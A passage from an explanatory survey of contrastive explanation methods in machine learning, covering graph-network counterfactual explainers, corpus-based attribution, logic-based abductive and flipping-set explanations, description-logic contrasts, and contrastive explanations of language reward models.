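| Activity against lung cancer | 62.2% / 92.1% | 31.4% / 97.1% | 63.8% / 100% |
| Artificial graph with "house" patterns | 45.6% / 72.2% | 41.1% / 75.3% | 68.2% / 76.7% |
| Artificial graph with cycles | 59.7% / 100% | 31.9% / 100% | 81.9% / 100% |
| Citations between papers | 90.1% / 66.7% | 82.0% / 69.5% | 94.5% / 71.0% |

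CF² has an advantage here because it optimises almost exactly what the scores measure. Unlike the 2018 method's 100%, the scores are still informative because they include the failures. For more than a third of the cancer compounds, the selected edges did not preserve the prediction.

Tan and colleagues combine the two percentages into a harmonic mean, which doesn't show how often one explanation meets both conditions. For the "house" patterns, the share that meets both could be from 45% to 68%. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which applies a single mask to time series, defines a separate score for the probability that both conditions hold together. There is also an error in one of the reported comparisons, where the methods selected features of papers instead of citations. The harmonic mean printed for GNNExplainer is 72.8%, but its two percentages give 83.3%, which almost eliminates the lead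 of CF², at 83.6%.

A more independent test compares the explanations with a known answer. Tan and colleagues kept only mutagens with nitrobenzene and non-mutagens without it, which left 2,301 of the 4,337 molecules. CF² found 89% of the correct edges, and 65% of the edges it selected were correct. Its combined score was 72.6%, compared with 68.9% for GNNExplainer, a much smaller lead than on necessity. The selection also made the task unusually clean, because it removed the 1,953 of 2,401 mutagens that contain no nitrobenzene.

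Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, got worse results when they ran CF² with α at 0, so that only removal counted. On one artificial graph, CF² failed to change the class in 76% of cases, compared with 50% for CF-GNNExplainer. On a second, the failure rates were 99% and 9%. CF² failed less often on the third, at 25% compared with 37%. For whole graphs, its failure rate ranged from 50% on the mutagenicity data to 100% on a set of proteins.

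Kosan and colleagues suggest that the size term overwhelms the conditions, which would make α ineffective. That is hard to reconcile with the explanations being three to five times as large as CF-GNNExplainer's on the artificial graphs. The test shows that the search for deletions is unreliable, but it leaves out half of the method, so it doesn't show that combining the conditions is a mistake.

Their other results are for a version of CF² that counts only sufficiency. The sets of ten edges it selected with different random seeds had an overlap of 0.77 on the mutagenicity data and about 0.34 on the proteins, where 1 would mean identical sets. When Kosan and colleagues removed the explanations from the graphs and retrained the network, it could often still predict the classes. The rest of the graph evidently contained enough evidence, as the second nitrobenzene did.

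Newer methods keep the combination but achieve it differently. *RACE* (2026) describes two such methods from 2025. NSEG optimises a lower bound on necessity and sufficiency together, and C2Explainer lets users restrict the permitted changes.

### Why deletion reveals no absences

Both of CF²'s conditions concern edges already in the graph. The subgraph it selects resembles a pertinent positive, but the altered graph comes from deleting edges, not adding them, so it cannot be a pertinent negative.

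The invented classifier labels a molecule non-mutagenic because it has no complete nitrobenzene, and no deletion can create one. So no mask can meet the removal condition for such a molecule, and an empty selection already meets the other condition. Of the 2,301 molecules that Tan and colleagues selected, 1,853 (about four in five) are non-mutagens. The paper reports no separate scores for the two classes, so it isn't clear how CF² explained the non-mutagens.

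The same problem arises when predicting whether real molecules are mutagenic. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, looked for molecules that are contained whole in a larger molecule with a different label. They found that 14% of the molecules in the MUTAG dataset were, including a mutagenic molecule contained in a non-mutagenic one. The additional atoms in the larger molecule behave like a pertinent negative, because adding them to the smaller molecule gives one with the other label. These labels come from the data, and a classifier may not reproduce them. A method that only deletes parts of the smaller molecule will never encounter the additional atoms. Weinbauer and colleagues conclude that an explanation can always pass the deletion test and still provide no information about the classifier.

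The program can only delete edges because it multiplies each mask entry by 1 if the edge exists and by 0 if it doesn't, as De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Edge Deletion*. Changing the entry for a missing edge doesn't change the product, so the gradient for that entry is always zero and the search never adds the edge. De Sanctis and colleagues' own program, XPlore, starts from a slightly randomised copy of the graph's connections and adjusts those directly, which lets it add edges as well as delete them. It can find a graph of a different class where deletion alone cannot, but they warn that the molecules it produces may be chemically impossible.

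*ATEX-CF* (2026) uses techniques for attacking graph networks to find promising additions, much as the 2018 method borrowed from attacks on image classifiers. Additions matter most for predictions that something is safe. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a classifier that predicts that drugs A and B are safe together. An explanation that only removes edges can show what the prediction depends on, but a doctor would also want to know which additional drug would make the combination dangerous.

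Allowing additions gives up the main benefit of CF², which is that one selection serves as both halves of the explanation. The selection is a subgraph of the original graph, so it cannot include an added edge.

### Contrast with real graphs

Deleting edges may also give misleading results about the edges that are present. In *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020) trained a network to recognise graphs containing a clique, a group of nodes all connected to each other. When they deleted edges one at a time, the most important edge appeared to be one outside the clique. Deleting that edge split the graph in two, and the network was trained only on connected graphs, so its output probably changed because the split graph was unlike its training data.

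Their method, CoGE, therefore compares the graph only with real ones: the ten most similar graphs with the same label and the ten most similar with a different label. It gives each node of the explained graph a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The distance to another graph is the lowest cost of moving all this weight onto the other graph's nodes, where a move costs more if the network represents the two nodes differently. The program then chooses the weights that minimise

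distance to different-label graphs − distance to same-label graphs + distance to the same graph with equal weights.

The program lowers the weight of a node that has no counterpart in the different-label graphs, because moving that weight to those graphs would add a lot to the distance from them. It also lowers the weight of a node that has a close counterpart in the same-label graphs, because that increases the distance to them. The nodes that explain the class are therefore those with the lowest weights. The last term discourages unnecessary departures from equal weights.

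For a mutagenic molecule, CoGE picked out a group of one nitrogen and two oxygens, along with a nearby carbon next to another oxygen. The group of nitrogen and two oxygens also occurs in a few non-mutagenic molecules, but Faber and colleagues found it together with the carbon and its neighboring oxygen only in mutagenic ones.

The accuracy test used 1,600 artificial graphs, which were random trees with either cycles or cliques attached. The correct explanation was the set of edges in those attached structures. CoGE identified 99% of the edges in cliques and 78% of those in cycles, while GNNExplainer identified 73% and 43%. Random guessing identified 58% and 41%.

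None of the three rival methods did clearly better than guessing on the cycles, possibly because the network detects cliques and labels everything else as a cycle. The real reason for the label would then be the absence of a clique, but that explanation would be scored as wrong on this test. CoGE could not give that explanation anyway, because it assigns weights only to nodes in the graph. But it does supply real graphs of the other class, where a reader could look for what is missing.

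### A corpus and a foil

Many networks return no class at all. They turn an image into a representation, a list of numbers that other programs can use, and no single number in it need mean anything to a person. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, explain such a representation by comparing it with two sets of examples. The user chooses a corpus, such as pictures of dogs, and a foil set, such as pictures of cats. The method, COCOA, computes

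score = average similarity to the corpus − average similarity to the foil set.

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two representations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. An ordinary attribution method then measures how much each part of the image contributes to the score. Take an invented picture of a dog:

| Picture | Similarity to dogs | Similarity to cats | Score |
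|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| fur hidden | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| ears hidden | 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.15 |

Hiding the fur lowers the similarity to dogs by 0.30, and hiding the ears lowers it by 0.20, so the fur matters more by that measure alone. When cats are included as the foil, the fur contributes nothing because cats have it too, and the ears contribute 0.25. The user also chooses the foil, whereas the 2018 method uses whichever rival class is easiest to reach.

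Lin and colleagues tested COCOA on two networks trained on unlabeled photographs and on one that detects abnormal bone X-rays. They blurred the pixels of each image in order of importance and tracked the predicted probability of the corpus class, which should fall quickly if the order is right. For X-rays of the corpus class, with one of the three attribution methods, the average probability was 0.42 for COCOA, 0.62 for the corpus without a foil and 0.63 for a random order. Nearly all of the improvement over a random order therefore came from the foil. COCOA had the best results in almost every comparison.

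The results were weaker for questions such as which parts of a dog picture resemble cats. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, restoring COCOA's chosen pixels to a blurred picture from outside the corpus class gave the corpus class an average probability of at most 0.0017. Restoring pixels in random order gave 0.0005. COCOA's ranking was better than chance, but the classifier still gave the corpus class almost no probability.

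With CLIP, captions can replace the example pictures. Lin and colleagues asked which pixels looked like a mountain rather than clouds, and COCOA highlighted the mountain. When they swapped the captions, it highlighted the clouds. An older method that measures only an image's similarity to itself highlighted both. COCOA cannot explain a corpus that the network has learned nothing about, and Lin and colleagues leave detecting such cases to future work.

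Later work also supports using examples from other classes. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) explains text classifiers by comparing the classifier's activations on a text with its activations on reference texts. Its attributions were best with references from other classes and worst with references from the same class.

All of these methods score only what the input contains. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shows which regions of one image bring it closer to another and which move it away. When a picture of a bee is compared with a picture of a fly, the bee's wings bring the two closer and its stripes move them apart. If the method explained the fly picture instead, it would have no stripes to highlight.

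Exchanging parts between real images doesn't separate the effects of presence and absence either, because each swap adds something and removes something at the same time. When Hesse and colleagues applied a method of this kind to their small network that detects green pixels, it correctly identified the green pixel as what distinguished the two classes, but it could not show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence or its absence.

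## Logical and simple models: explanations that can be proved

A pertinent positive suffices for the prediction only when every other feature is switched off. A proof could cover every combination of the other features. Researchers can sometimes find such a proof by writing the model as logical formulas and giving them to an automated reasoner, a program that decides whether one statement follows from others.

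### Guarantees and flipping sets

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of explanation for these models. An abductive explanation is a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. The other kind is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while the rest of the input stays the same. Many logicians call this a contrastive explanation, but "flipping set" is less confusing. Both kinds must be minimal, with no unnecessary members. A flipping set may mix additions and deletions. With yes-or-no features, a pertinent negative is a flipping set with only additions.

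The flu classifier gives the patient with a cough, a fever and a cold a score of 12. If a doctor knew nothing about a patient, the score could be as low as −31, for someone with sputum and chills and none of the other symptoms. Each of our patient's values raises this worst case: the cough by 3, the fever by 11, the cold by 8, the absence of sputum by 11 and the absence of chills by 10. A set of values guarantees a prediction of flu if its points add up to more than 31. Four minimal sets meet this condition.

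| Values that guarantee flu | Lowest possible score | Symptoms left free |
|---|---|---|
| fever, no sputum, no chills | 1 | cough, cold |
| cough, cold, no sputum, no chills | 1 | fever |
| cough, fever, cold, no chills | 1 | sputum |
| cough, fever, cold, no sputum | 2 | chills |

The smallest abductive explanation is therefore that fever is present, sputum is absent and chills are absent. To overturn the diagnosis, a change must lower the patient's score by at least 12 points. No single change is enough, because the largest reduction is 11 points, but nine of the ten pairs of changes are. The exception is changing both cough and cold, which lowers the score by 11 points and leaves it at 1.

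Each of these lists determines the other. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the flipping sets, and vice versa. In the example, changing both symptoms in a flipping pair gives pneumonia, so a guarantee has to fix at least one symptom from each of the nine pairs. Cough and cold are the only two symptoms the doctor can leave free together. Any other guarantee leaves just one symptom free, so the table has four rows.

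The general proof is short because Reiter established the same relationship in the 1980s, in work on diagnosing faulty systems. The statements "the patient has these five values" and "the classifier does not output flu" contradict each other. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of values that preserves the contradiction, and a flipping set is a minimal set of values that must be dropped to resolve it.

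### What "fever alone" leaves out

Without a confidence margin, the pertinent positive for this patient was fever alone. But a fever does not guarantee a flu diagnosis. The other four symptoms can occur in 16 combinations, and the classifier diagnoses flu in only six of them. Fever sufficed because the search treated the other symptoms, including sputum and chills, as absent. After adding the absence of sputum and chills to the explanation, only cough and cold can vary, and the classifier diagnoses flu in all four combinations.

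The pertinent negative was sputum and chills, so combining the two halves of the original explanation happens to give the guarantee in the first row. This works because cough and cold can only raise the flu score, so switching them off was already the worst case. Combining the halves fails for the second patient, who also has sputum and scores 1. Her pertinent positive is again fever alone, because the search switches off her sputum, and her pertinent negative is chills. But fever without chills doesn't guarantee flu, since a patient with only fever and sputum scores −10. Her only abductive explanation is cough, fever, cold and no chills. Changing any one of these four flips her diagnosis. Ignatiev and colleagues note that the features that can flip a prediction by themselves are exactly those in every abductive explanation.

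The stronger guarantee of an abductive explanation holds whatever values the other features take, including combinations that no real input would have, such as a loan applicant with no income and an enormous mortgage, or a photograph with noise everywhere outside a few pixels. The explanation must rule out a change of prediction in these cases too, so it may be much longer than a practical question requires.

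The duality also holds only if any other class can be the foil. To explain why a digit is a 3 rather than an 8, Ignatiev and colleagues suggest a separate procedure. It starts by letting every pixel vary and requiring the prediction to be 8. It then restores the pixels to their original values one at a time, as long as an 8 remains possible. The pixels that cannot be restored form the explanation.

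### Finding every explanation

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the duality on boosted trees, models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They trained models with 50 trees per class, each three levels deep, on six datasets, and listed every abductive explanation and every flipping set for every input. In these 2020 experiments, the average time per input ranged from 0.1 to 16.9 seconds across the datasets. German Credit, the dataset of loan applications, was the slowest, and one of its applications took 193 seconds. In principle the method applies to any model that can be written in logic, including a neural network, but the experiments covered only ensembles of trees.

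The average German Credit application had 59 abductive explanations and 67 flipping sets. All 59 explanations are correct, and there is no logical reason to show the applicant one rather than another. Ignatiev and colleagues think users may prefer flipping sets because they are smaller, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features depending on the dataset, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for abductive explanations. But a small flipping set also tells the user less, only that at least one change to those features would have changed the prediction.

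Listing the flipping sets can expose a bad reason for a prediction. In another experiment, boosted trees learned to tell real handwritten digits from fakes drawn by a generative network, and classified 80% of the test images correctly. For one real 6, many flipping sets were single pixels at the edge of the image. The generator sometimes leaves a few grey pixels there and real digits seldom have any, so the model had learned to treat them as a sign of a fake. It classified the image as real partly because those grey pixels were absent, which has nothing to do with the shape of a 6.

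The same experiment compared the flipping sets with SHAP, a popular feature attribution method based on game theory. For 100 images, Ignatiev and colleagues collected the pixels in the smallest flipping sets, about 60 of the 784 in each image, and found that 40% of them were also among SHAP's most important pixels. Two random selections of that size would share about 8% of their pixels.

### The smallest pertinent positive for a simple model

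Artelt and Hammer keep the weaker notion of sufficiency, in which the other features sit at their base values, and look for a proof that a pertinent positive is as small as possible. (For pertinent negatives they use existing solvers for counterfactuals, which they regard as the same problem.) They do without the weight c of the original method by making the class a condition:

minimise ‖x′‖₁ subject to h(x′) = t₀

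Here x′ is the altered input, h is the classifier and t₀ is the original class. How hard the problem is depends on h.

- For a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, the condition is a linear inequality. A standard solver finds the true minimum or proves that no solution exists.
- For a quadratic classifier the permitted region may be irregular, and the solver finds a valid answer that may not be the smallest.
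- Learning vector quantization gives an input the class of the nearest stored prototype. The program solves one problem for each prototype of the right class and keeps the best answer. If all prototypes use the same measure of distance, these problems are linear too.

Minimising ‖x′‖₁ switches most features off, but it also shrinks the ones it keeps. If symptoms in the flu classifier could have any strength from 0 to 1, the smallest answer would be a fever of just over 10/11 (about 0.91), which is barely enough to lift the score above zero. Artelt and Hammer therefore add a second phase that leaves the switched-off features off and moves the others as close as possible to their original values without changing the class. In the example, this restores the fever to 1.

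The first phase is flawed because its formula uses only the class of the original input, so every input of that class gets the same first-phase answer. For example, a patient with a cough and a cold but no fever scores 1, and the first phase again returns a fever of 0.91. The second phase can't reduce the fever without losing the diagnosis, and can't bring back the cough or the cold, so the "pertinent positive" is a fever that the patient doesn't have. Limiting each feature to values between zero and its original value would solve the problem, but Artelt and Hammer present such limits as optional.

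Their stricter version, in which each feature either keeps its exact original value or goes to zero, avoids it altogether. The aim is to keep as few features as possible. This generally requires trying a huge number of combinations, but in a linear classifier each feature contributes separately, so the program can sort the contributions and keep the largest until the total is high enough. For our first patient, the contributions are 11, 8 and 3, and the total has to exceed 10, or reach 15 with the margin of 5, so sorting gives the same answers as before. The same sorting works for Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier that treats features as independent. Artelt and Hammer warn that some inputs may have no solution, but keeping the whole input is always a solution.

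They tested the two-phase method on data about irises, wines, house prices and breast tumours, scaled so that each feature averaged zero. The table compares the number of features in the pertinent positive with how many of them also changed in the pertinent negative.

| Data (number of features) | Logistic regression: kept / also changed | Quadratic: kept / also changed | Prototypes: kept / also changed |
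|---|---|---|---|
| Irises (4) | 1.0 / 1.0 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 1.0 / 0.0 |
| House prices (9) | 1.0 / 1.0 | 3.3 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Wines (13) | 1.0 / 1.0 | 5.3 / 5.3 | 1.6 / 1.1 |
| Breast tumours (30) | 1.0 / 1.0 | 12.6 / 12.6 | 1.0 / 0.04 |

The stricter version also kept one feature for logistic regression, and Artelt and Hammer take this as strong evidence for the two-phase method. That evidence is weaker if the first phase gives everyone in a class the same feature. Artelt and Hammer also describe the overlap between the positives and the negatives as small, and say that explanations with a large overlap are less informative. The overlap is small compared with the number of features in the data, but for two of the three models it includes every feature in the pertinent positive. For logistic regression, the explanation amounts to "because of this feature, and because this feature is not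 different". One would expect this with two classes, because the feature with the largest weight is the easiest to use both for keeping the class and for changing it.

### What two cases share

Two explanations proved separately may not be comparable. If a fever guarantees one patient's outcome and sputum guarantees another's, the reader must still work out the contrast. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines the two explanations together. Given two cases with different outcomes, its program returns a formula for each case and a third formula, the context, that both cases share. Each case's formula, combined with the context, must guarantee that case's outcome. The program minimises the total length of the three formulas and breaks ties in favour of the largest shared context.

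We can compare our flu patient with the pneumonia patient who has all five symptoms. If the formulas may only list symptoms, the shared context is fever. The flu patient's formula is no sputum and no chills, and the pneumonia patient's is sputum and chills. Both patients also have cough and cold, but neither guarantee depends on them. Geibinger and colleagues also restricted formulas to plain lists in their tests of single instances. Without this restriction, the shared context could grow to "fever, and either chills or no sputum", which is true of both patients but of little use.

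Often only one case exists, and the program has to invent the other. Geibinger and colleagues show that the answer then depends on whether one asks for the smallest change or the shortest reasons. Their example is a large bird with a pouched beak, a white body, webbed feet and no grey on its wings. One classifier calls any bird with a pouch a pelican. Another calls a bird a seagull if it is small, has no pouch, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The smallest change that makes this bird a seagull is to remove the pouch and make the bird small, since its white body and webbed feet already fit. The shortest reasons for being a seagull are small size, no pouch and a grey wing, so asking for those adds a grey wing that this bird doesn't need. When the foil is "not this class", the smallest change is the flipping set with the fewest members.

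The cost is high. The program has to find a short formula and also verify it against every possible input, and the verification alone is already a hard problem. Geibinger and colleagues prove that most of their problems are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than the well-known NP-complete problems. Their demonstrations use decision trees three or four levels deep, with four to seven yes-or-no tests in all. For one iris, the tree's answer was versicolor because the petal was between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide. A wider petal would have made it virginica. (The paper's text names a longer petal instead, but by its own formulas, failing the 4.75 cm test alone leaves this flower a versicolor.)

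### Alice, Bob and the missing journal

Some systems reach their conclusions from explicit rules and facts, so researchers already have a logical model to work with. Description logics are languages for writing such rules, and large medical vocabularies use them. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) defines explanations for questions of the form "Why does this conclusion hold for a, but not for b?" Here the fact and the foil are two individuals, a and b.

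In one example, a company interviews anyone who is qualified and has published in a journal. People are qualified if they lead a research group or have funding, and postdocs cannot lead groups. Alice leads a group, has NSF funding, and has published in AIJ, which is a journal, so she gets an interview. Bob is a postdoc who has published at AAAI, which the data do not list as a journal, so he does not get one.

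Koopmann and colleagues look for one pattern that fits both Alice and Bob, with placeholders for their names. Two separate explanations might give different routes to being qualified, one being that Alice leads a group and has a journal paper, and the other that Bob would need funding and a journal paper.

| Part | Pattern | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonality | x published at y | published at AIJ | published at AAAI |
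| Difference | y is a journal | AIJ is a journal | AAAI would have to be one |
| Difference | x has funding from z | has funding from the NSF | would need a funder |

The whole pattern must be true of Alice and must guarantee her interview, with no part that could be removed without losing that guarantee. The commonality must also be true of Bob. The differences are what he lacks, and adding them would get him an interview too. An explanation can also include a conflict. Suppose funding did not make people qualified. Bob would then have to lead a group to qualify, which contradicts his being a postdoc. The explanation lists "Bob is a postdoc" as a conflict, a fact that would have to be removed for the alternative to be consistent.

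Unlike in the flu example, every absence here is from Bob's record. In a description logic, adding facts never cancels a conclusion, so nothing missing from Alice's record can help explain her interview.

Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanations*, extend the idea to questions about one individual, such as why Bob counts as a theorist rather than an AI expert. They also include the rules in the explanation and separate the facts that already hold for the foil from the missing ones. When several explanations are possible, they prefer the one whose reasons for the fact and the foil are most alike. When the question compares two individuals, such as Alice and Bob, in the simplest logic, this makes the search easy. The program takes a proof about Alice, replaces her name with Bob's and checks which of the resulting statements are missing.

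This preference can lead to explanations that require more of the foil than necessary. In another example from Koopmann and colleagues, professors are qualified, and qualified nominees get a job offer. Alice is a professor and a nominee. Bob is qualified for some other reason but has not been nominated. Replacing Alice with Bob in her proof implies that he would have to be a professor and a nominee. This is the best possible match by Mahmood and colleagues' measure, but Bob needed only the nomination. Koopmann and colleagues find that answer by letting the explanation refer to conclusions, such as "qualified", as well as to the recorded facts.

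The amount of computation depends on what the explanation has to minimise. Finding a difference with nothing superfluous takes a manageable number of calls to the reasoner. Finding the one with the fewest statements is much harder in the worst case. Avoiding conflicts can require an explanation exponentially larger than the original problem, because the program may have to invent many new individuals, but conflicts were rare in practice. On knowledge bases with at most 10,000 rules and facts, Koopmann and colleagues' prototype answered about 35 of every 50 randomly generated questions within ten minutes, taking an average of 2.8 seconds for the simpler of two logics and 8.8 for the richer one. Mahmood and colleagues needed 0.4 seconds on average with the substitution method.

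Both evaluations measured sizes and running times, but not whether anyone found the explanations useful. The commonality, the main advantage over two separate explanations, was usually empty or tiny. It averaged less than half a statement in the tests by Koopmann and colleagues, who attribute the explanations' simplicity to the simple data in many of the knowledge bases.

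## Language models and reward models: contrasting whole texts

Koopmann and colleagues could state exactly what Bob lacked because his record was a list of facts. An ordinary sentence is harder to treat this way because no word in it means "absent" and its words depend on each other. If a program classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and a review reads "The film was not bad", deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "film" leaves an ungrammatical one. Replacing a word with a blank or a mask symbol is not neutral either, just as covering part of a photograph with a black patch is not.

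Adding a word is just as awkward. A ten-word sentence has eleven places to insert one, so a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 550,000 possible insertions, nearly all of which produce nonsense.

A language model's answer is a text rather than a class. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) explain why a model chose one token (a word or part of a word) rather than another, out of tens of thousands of possibilities. The other token is the foil, but the explanation covers only one small step of a long answer. Whole answers are harder to compare. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that summarises news and explains that a summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that a summary of an article on the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony,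 but can't predict the wording. Two answers with different wording may therefore still count as the same, and somebody has to decide when they count as different.

### Models that compare two answers

One way around this is to explain a model that does choose from a short list. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer's quality. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, then use its scores to train a language model to write answers people prefer.

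The number has no meaning by itself. In the usual training method, which follows a formula by Bradley and Terry, only the difference between two rewards matters:

probability that answer A is better than answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)).

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) treats each comparison of two answers as a classification with two classes, "A is better" and "B is better". The answer with the higher reward is called the chosen one and the other the rejected one. An explanation is a set of new comparisons, each between a rewritten version of one answer and the original of the other.

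The rewriting works on named attributes of the whole text, much as CEM-MAF worked on named concepts. The 15 attributes include helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness, clarity, neutrality and verbosity. For each attribute, the program follows three steps.

1. It asks a language model, GPT-4o, to find the words in both answers that are relevant to the attribute.
2. It asks GPT-4o to make the chosen answer worse on that attribute, or the rejected answer better, by changing the text around those words.
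3. It gives the result to the reward model. If a worsened chosen answer now scores below the rejected one, or an improved rejected answer scores above the chosen one, the rewrite is a counterfactual. Otherwise it is a semifactual.

This produces 30 rewrites for each comparison, 15 of each answer. The reward model only sorts the finished rewrites, so the method works with any reward model that a user can query, but it can't guarantee that any of the rewrites will reverse the preference.

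Jiang and colleagues illustrate the sorting with a student who asks how to pass a molecular chemistry exam. The rejected answer is "Sounds tricky... maybe read a book?" The rewards shown for their example in the table are invented, including the 0.5 for the rejected answer.

| Version of the chosen answer | Change | Reward | Probability of being better than the rejected answer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
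| "Revise bonding types and practise with a friend." | none | 2.0 | 82% | original |
| "Revise some things and practise with a friend." | less helpful | 1.1 | 65% | semifactual |
| "Revise bonding types and copy from a friend." | less harmless | −0.4 | 29% | counterfactual |

The counterfactual serves as a pertinent negative, because it shows that the original answer wins partly by containing no encouragement to cheat. The semifactual is further from a pertinent positive. It shows that the answer would still have won without naming a topic to revise, but not which parts of the answer would have been enough alone. A reader also can't assume that the answer would still win if two semifactual changes were made together. Two changes that each lower the answer's score by 0.9 might each leave it ahead, but if their effects add up, together they would lower the score to 0.2 and reverse the preference.

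The semifactuals also mix changes that raise the reward with changes that don't. If a ruder version of the chosen answer had scored 2.4, it would have counted as a semifactual, like the vague version, even though rudeness had raised the reward. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest finer categories.

### Reversing a preference in both directions

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three small reward models from the OpenAssistant community. Two of them, v1 and v2, had 0.4 billion parameters and the same architecture but different training data. The third had 1.4 billion parameters. The comparisons came from three collections of human preferences. Two had short answers, with one collection about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness. The third, HelpSteer2, had answers that run to about 800 words. The researchers drew five random samples of 30 comparisons from each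 collection.

They compared their rewrites with those of Polyjuice, an older program for generating counterfactual text, and with 15 random rewrites by GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of comparisons for which each method found at least one counterfactual and, in the last column, at least one semifactual for both answers.

| Data | Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Both answers | Semifactuals for both |
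|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Polyjuice | 74% | 40% | 26% | 89% |
| Harmlessness | random rewrites | 64% | 38% | 22% | 86% |
| Harmlessness | attributes | 76% | 85% | 69% | 90% |
| Helpfulness | Polyjuice | 97% | 14% | 13% | 87% |
| Helpfulness | random rewrites | 84% | 23% | 21% | 81% |
| Helpfulness | attributes | 81% | 98% | 80% | 74% |
| HelpSteer2 | random rewrites | 86% | 5% | 4% | 54% |
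| HelpSteer2 | attributes | 83% | 39% | 33% | 84% |

Almost any careless rewrite makes a good answer worse, so the attributes made little difference for the chosen answers. The attribute-based rewrites outperformed the random ones only on the rejected answers, which a rewrite has to improve. But the method told GPT-4o to improve those answers, and the random rewrites had no such instruction. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of the 15 attributes from the benefit of the instruction. Asking GPT-4o for 15 better versions of each rejected answer, without naming any attribute, would have shown how much the attributes contribute.

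The rewrites can also be large. On the harmlessness data, their average word-level edit distance was 0.65. The measure appears to run from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely different text), so a typical rewrite replaced more than half of a short answer. These rewrites changed the meaning less than those from the two other methods, with a semantic distance of 0.36 against about 0.70. For the long HelpSteer2 answers, the word-level distance was lower, at 0.31.

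### A question about dog fights

In one comparison from the harmlessness data, the prompt is about betting on dog fights. The chosen answer avoids the question, and the rejected one engages with it. Jiang and colleagues rewrote both answers and scored the rewrites with v2.

Three rewrites of the chosen answer reversed the preference. Two encouraged more discussion of dog fights and one added something irrelevant. Five rewrites of the rejected answer also reversed it. Arguments against the betting raised the reward, as one would hope, but so did detailed advice on how to recognise a winning dog, and one answer with such advice scored higher than the original refusal. Making the refusal disrespectful or adding false information to it also raised its reward. Two reward models with 8 billion parameters also tended to reward disrespectful rewrites.

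To choose the dog-fight example, the researchers first ranked the attributes by how often changing each one reversed a model's preference over many comparisons, then looked for single comparisons that followed the same ranking. On the chosen answers in the harmlessness data, v2's ranking had almost no correlation with either of the other models' rankings, while those two had a correlation of 0.68 with each other. Harmlessness, refusal to answer, sensitivity and neutrality had the most effect on v2's preferences, and v2 was the only one of the three trained on harmlessness data. The method therefore detected a difference that the researchers already had reason to expect, which is better evidence for the method than coverage alone.

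In another example, the chosen answer declines to give private information about a phone number. Five kinds of change reversed v1's preference, including a less appropriate tone and less assertiveness, while only changes to sensitivity and informativeness reversed v2's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v2 has the more trustworthy basis for its preference. But if a model gives the chosen answer a larger lead in reward, fewer changes will reverse its preference, even if its rewards depend on the same attributes. It would be fairer to compare how far each change lowers the reward, relative to that model's usual spread of rewards.

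### When a rewrite changes more than its attribute

In the dog-fight example, the rewrites for appropriateness, correctness, harmlessness, neutrality and relevance all raised the rejected answer's reward by arguing against the betting. The reward model may be responding only to that shared argument rather than to five separate qualities, so a reader who sees only the label "relevance" next to the higher reward could wrongly conclude that greater relevance raised it.

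Some side effects are harder to see. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors, whatever attribute it is asked to change. To measure such effects, they had a language model reverse the sentiment of answers, then reverse it back. The answers came from the collection that also supplied the helpfulness and harmlessness data. The rewards should have returned to their original distribution if the model had changed nothing else, but they did not.

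This can mislead. For example, a hypothetical reward model gives 2 points for a friendly tone and 3 for no typing errors. A rejected answer is unfriendly and has typing errors, and the chosen answer has a reward of 4.

| Version of the rejected answer | Tone | Typing errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | unfriendly | yes | 0 |
| rewritten to be friendly | friendly | no | 5 |
| rewritten back | unfriendly | no | 3 |

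The friendly version scores higher than the chosen answer, so the method of Jiang and colleagues would list friendliness as a reason for the original preference. But friendliness adds only 2 points, which would not have been enough to reverse the preference. Reber and colleagues get the right figure by comparing the two rewrites, 5 − 3 = 2, since neither has typing errors.

The proof that this works assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their contribution to the reward adds to that of the attribute. A rewriter that lengthens answers to make them helpful and shortens them to make them unhelpful would violate the first assumption. The correction also applies to the average over many answers, so the side effects may not cancel in a single comparison. But if the version rewritten back has a very different reward from the original in that comparison,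 the user has reason to distrust the attribute's label.

### Changing the prompt

Someone who wants to explain a language model's own answer has no second answer to compare it with. In *CELL your Model* (2024), Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar get one by changing the prompt. Luss and Dhurandhar also worked on the earlier image methods, but they replace the class label with a score chosen by the user for how far two answers differ. The search has the form

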